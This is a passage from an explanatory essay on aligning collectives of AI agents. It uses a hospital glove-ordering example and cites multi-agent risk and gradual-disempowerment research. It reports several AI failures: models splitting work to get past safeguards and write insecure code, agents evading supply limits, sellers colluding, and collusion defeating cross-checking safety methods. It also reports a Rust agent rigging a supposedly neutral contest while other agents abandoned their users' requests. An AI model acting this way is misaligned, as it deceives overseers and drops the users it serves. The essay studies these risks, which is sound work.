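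A group can also do things that none of its members can do alone. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes an experiment in which researchers tried to get AI models to write code with security holes. Individual models succeeded less than 3 percent of the time. When the researchers split the work between a capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker model without them, the success rate was 43 percent, which testing each model separately would not have revealed.

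One could object that the glove agents were never properly aligned. An agent that cared about patients everywhere, and not just its own hospital's supply, might have held back. Whether this objection holds depends largely on what "aligned" means. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* calls a system aligned if it acts on the values of whoever it serves, but some writers also require its actions to be good.

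The broader meaning weakens the premise but doesn't remove it. Suppose one hospital has an emergency and needs 100 extra boxes. The agents at the other four hospitals each send 100, unaware that the others are doing the same. The first hospital now has 300 boxes too many, and the other four may run short. These agents care about everyone's patients, but they have no way to decide which of them should help.

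A different objection to Critch's story is that an aligned company could automate as fast as its rivals and pass the profits on to its human shareholders, so competition need not favour misaligned companies. This is a good objection if alignment takes little time or money, but if it slows companies down, competition will work against the aligned ones. Even a company that serves its shareholders may harm other people, for example by polluting their water.

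So the argument succeeds, but its conclusion is only that aligning the members *may* not be enough. How often aligning them falls short is an empirical question. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, one of whom described multi-agent systems as mainly a catalyst for other risks. The study also includes the view that proper controls on deployed AI systems could limit coordinated cyberattacks.

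### Drift on the scale of a society

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies similar reasoning to economies, cultures and states. These systems currently serve people fairly well, partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company. Less obviously, they also serve people because they depend on human work. Workers have received about 60 percent of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP. If AI does most of the work, people will have less to spend, and companies will have less reason to make what people want.

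Governments could change in a similar way. A state that taxes its citizens' work needs their cooperation, but it could ignore them if it taxed the profits of AI companies instead. No AI system has to seek power for this to happen. Kulveit and colleagues stress that society could drift from human interests even while each AI system does exactly what its user specified.

One institution may not be able to correct another. If the government supported people whose jobs had disappeared, for instance, those people would depend on the government just as it was losing its own reasons to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden.

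*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume AI progress will continue without interruption. The scenario is also a forecast based on incentives, not a record of events. Kulveit and colleagues suggest checking it by, for example, measuring AI's share of GDP separately from those of labour and capital, or tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. These measures do not require deciding whether the economy has a goal.

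### What a goal adds

A collective can do harm without a goal, but whether it has one affects what happens when somebody tries to stop the harm.

Suppose the supplier accepts no more than 220 boxes a week from each hospital. Total orders cannot exceed 1,100 a week, which is less than the supplier can make, so the backlog shrinks. Agents that follow the formula will order 220 boxes and wait. A group of agents with the goal of filling their warehouses would probably look for another way to get boxes, perhaps by opening more accounts or finding someone else to order for them.

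Workarounds alone do not show that a collective has a goal, since its members may have their own reasons to evade a limit. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to evade limits on AI whenever obeying them costs enough, and each could do so purely for its own profit. Suppose a supplier blocks one agent's extra order. If only that agent looks for a way around the block, its own incentives are enough to explain its behavior. If another agent whose own shelves are full places the order instead, that is better evidence of a shared goal.

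Mistaking a feedback loop for an organised group, or the reverse, can lead to the wrong fix. Someone who treats the six-week delay as a plot may replace the agent that seems to be leading it, and find that the new agent follows the same formula. If the agents are in fact organised, someone who sees only a feedback loop may impose a cap and assume that the problem is over.

### Limits, rules and objectives

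For the agents that follow a formula, the supplier can limit the outcome. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* mentions a similar device in financial markets, the *circuit breaker*, which temporarily halts trading when prices move too sharply. A circuit breaker for gloves might pause automatic ordering once delivery takes more than two weeks, until a person has looked into it. Any such limit also affects people with good reasons to exceed it, so a hospital that really needs 300 boxes should be able to ask someone to lift it.

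Now suppose the hospitals install more capable agents, each of which tries to get 200 boxes a week by any legal means. The supplier's output falls to 900 boxes, which it divides in proportion to orders. If every agent orders 200, each receives 180. But if one agent orders 229 instead, it gets its full 200 and the others get 175 each.

The others can do the same. If each agent orders just enough to get 200 boxes, assuming the others repeat their last orders, orders grow by a seventh in every round. After ten rounds, each agent orders about 760 boxes and still receives 180. The agents that flooded Anthropic's job queue were in a similar position. The supplier can no longer tell from the orders which hospital has an emergency.

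A cap on orders would give these agents a reason to open second accounts. Changing the rule for sharing would be better. If the supplier divides the gloves according to how many each hospital used last year, every hospital gets 180 boxes whatever it orders, so inflating an order achieves nothing. *Mechanism design* is the study of how to write such rules so that people who pursue their own ends produce a good result. Critch and Anthropic both think groups of AI agents need more of it.

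An agent could exploit the new rule by encouraging its hospital to waste gloves this year to get a larger share next year. Kolt (2026), who applies the law and economics of agency relationships to AI, warns more generally that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work well on AI agents, because their decisions are hard to interpret and they act at great speed and scale. Before relying on a sharing rule, the supplier should let some agents try to exploit it.

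Finally, suppose the five agents form a buying group. They write down a shared objective of keeping their hospitals supplied as cheaply as possible. They also agree on how to divide purchases and revise their plans, and they keep records for any agent that joins later. The group soon persuades the supplier to serve its members first, and a sixth hospital outside the group runs out of gloves.

A regulator could ban priority contracts, but the group might then buy up the supplier's output a month in advance. If the regulator banned that too, the group could look for a third method. Replacing one of the agents would not help much, because the new one would read the records and pursue the same objective. The regulator would do better to have the hospitals change the objective so that it rules out leaving other hospitals short. The hospitals should also decide who may edit the objective and make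 sure a person can stop the group.

The procedure for making decisions can matter as much as the written objective. In Anthropic's experiment with three agents each told to rewrite a program in a different language, some Mythos 5 agents settled the dispute with a performance contest. The Rust agent looked for a test that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned their users' requests. Anyone who wanted to influence the outcome would have had to influence the contest's rules, which were not in any of the original instructions.

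### Structures or larger agents?

The main proposals for aligning collectives differ on whether to think of a collective as an agent. Critch prefers not to, because he thinks calling these processes agents would cause more confusion than it is worth. He instead targets the structure that makes a harmful process likely. One can describe the disaster in his story as the work of many companies, which suggests giving every AI system strong preferences against harming humanity, or as the result of competition that gradually excluded people, which suggests making competition less intense. Critch thinks both remedies are probably necessary.

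Another reviewer of Critch's post replies that the biggest dangers involve agency and that the post distracts from them. This is partly a disagreement about where researchers should spend their time. The disagreement would matter less if researchers could tell which kind of system they were dealing with, since a structural remedy suits the agents inflating their orders but is a poor choice for the buying group.

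*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* also deals mostly with structure, but sorts failures by the agents' goals. *Miscoordination* is a failure to cooperate despite having the same goal, as with the four agents that all sent gloves. *Conflict* is a failure to cooperate between agents with different goals. *Collusion* is cooperation where people want competition. The paper's remedies include giving agents identities that others can check and making their actions reversible. It treats collective goals as a real but speculative danger, and in early 2025 it reported no known case of collective agency among advanced AI agents.

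*Gradual Disempowerment* considers the largest system to align, a whole civilisation of people and AI systems. It calls for research into "ecosystem alignment", or ways to preserve human values and influence in systems that contain both. The proposal mostly describes the problem, and Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan.

Jan Kulveit, one of the lead authors, is also looking for a theory that does treat some collectives as agents. *Hierarchical Agency* (2024) uses the term *superagent* for an agent made up of other agents, as a corporation is made up of departments. Kulveit wants mathematics that describes both levels in the same terms and can express conflicts between them, such as a superagent gaining agency at its members' expense. The alignment target would then include how a superagent treats its members, and Kulveit hopes to define what it would mean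 for a superagent to be kind to them.

The theory does not exist yet, but a review of *Hierarchical Agency* offers a toy model. Two players each choose heads, choose tails or toss a coin. A player who expects the other to outguess any fixed choice has a good reason to toss. But two tosses can't be the single best joint choice for any goal the pair might have, because some particular combination of heads and tails would always do at least as well. So each player can have a goal even when the pair has none. Jørgensen and colleagues have since used causal abstraction to develop a much fuller test of when a group is an agent, though it doesn't cover how the group should treat its members.

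The researcher Richard Ngo is looking for a *scale-free* theory of agency, one that applies equally to a mind, a company and a country. Ngo thinks of all three as coalitions, and doubts that a coalition should maximise a weighted sum of what its members want. Suppose two people each want as much cake as possible. If one person's wishes have more weight, that person gets the whole cake. If the weights are equal, every way of dividing the cake gives the same total, so one person could still get nothing.

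Ngo proposes that members agree on a decision procedure in which each member does best by participating honestly, as when one person cuts the cake and the other chooses a piece. For the buying group, this suggests that the hospitals should pay attention to how the group divides gloves, because an objective based only on the number of boxes delivered would allow the group to give them all to one hospital.

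### Who is responsible

Talk of a collective's goals can draw attention away from the people who designed, deployed and supervised its agents. Grinbaum notes that the press was soon writing about a "rogue AI collective", and warns that these people receive less scrutiny once the collective is blamed.

The danger is real, but it comes from assuming that a system's having a goal settles who is to blame. A company's purchasing software might have a goal in every sense discussed so far, and the company would still have to answer for what the software does. Grinbaum holds that designers and deployers remain responsible to the people they put at risk, even when the agents act together in ways no designer intended.

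Looking only at individual agents can also hide which people are responsible. Each agent that inflated its orders was serving its hospital, and no hospital did anything unusual. The person best placed to prevent the problem was whoever at the supplier decided to share gloves in proportion to orders. In the formula case, whoever set up automatic ordering without a limit is more to blame. When the sixth hospital runs out, the hospitals that approved the buying group's objective are most responsible.

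The law may not follow these distinctions. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that liability often depends on whether someone failed to take reasonable care, and that courts have decided few cases about what developers and users should expect of AI agents. If several parties are liable, courts must also divide the responsibility. One existing approach is *joint and several liability*, under which the sixth hospital could recover all its losses from any one of the five, which could then seek contributions from the rest. This would give each hospital a reason to monitor the others' agents.

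### Whose values?

It is also unclear which values a collective should serve when people disagree. The hospitals could divide 900 boxes equally, or by past use, urgency or price. Past use favours large hospitals and price favours rich ones. Urgency seems fairest, but it gives every hospital a reason to exaggerate its need.

Adding up people's preferences doesn't avoid the choice, since there are many ways to add them up. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, the most standard way of training a model on many people's preferences amounts to a *Borda count*, a voting rule that gives each option points for its place in each person's ranking. Developers who use this method have therefore chosen a voting rule, whether or not they meant to. Other researchers reject adding up preferences and would instead prioritize the worst off or look for principles everyone could accept.

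People can act before they settle all of this. The five hospitals may never agree on how to share scarce gloves, but they could agree on a cap now, because they all prefer a one-week delay to a six-week one. A sharing rule requires more agreement, and a shared objective requires the most, because it will guide decisions that nobody has thought of yet. When values differ sharply, this is a reason to choose the least ambitious target that will work. Similarly, people with different ideas of a good society could agree that they do not want to lose all influence over the one they live in.

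### When division is safer

Better cooperation among AI agents can harm others. The buying group solved the problem of inflated orders but then left a sixth hospital without gloves. Debate and other safety methods in which AI systems check each other fail if the systems collude, so an operator who unites a group behind one objective may remove a safeguard. Any mistake in the objective will also affect everything the group does.

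Divided collectives can be dangerous too, as the inflated orders show. A unified group at least has an objective that people can read and change, if that objective really guides the group and people still have the power to change it. Keeping agents apart may also be harder than it sounds. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* found very few studies of whether restricting communication between agents, or training them differently, prevents collusion, though some researchers expect that it easily will. Anthropic's sellers, at least, colluded without any direct channel.

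A group can be unified for some purposes and divided for others. The hospitals' agents could share information about deliveries but negotiate prices separately. A different AI system, with its own instructions and no stake in the price of gloves, could check their records and report to a person. The hospitals might not need a buying group, since the supplier can stop the inflated orders by changing how it shares out the gloves.
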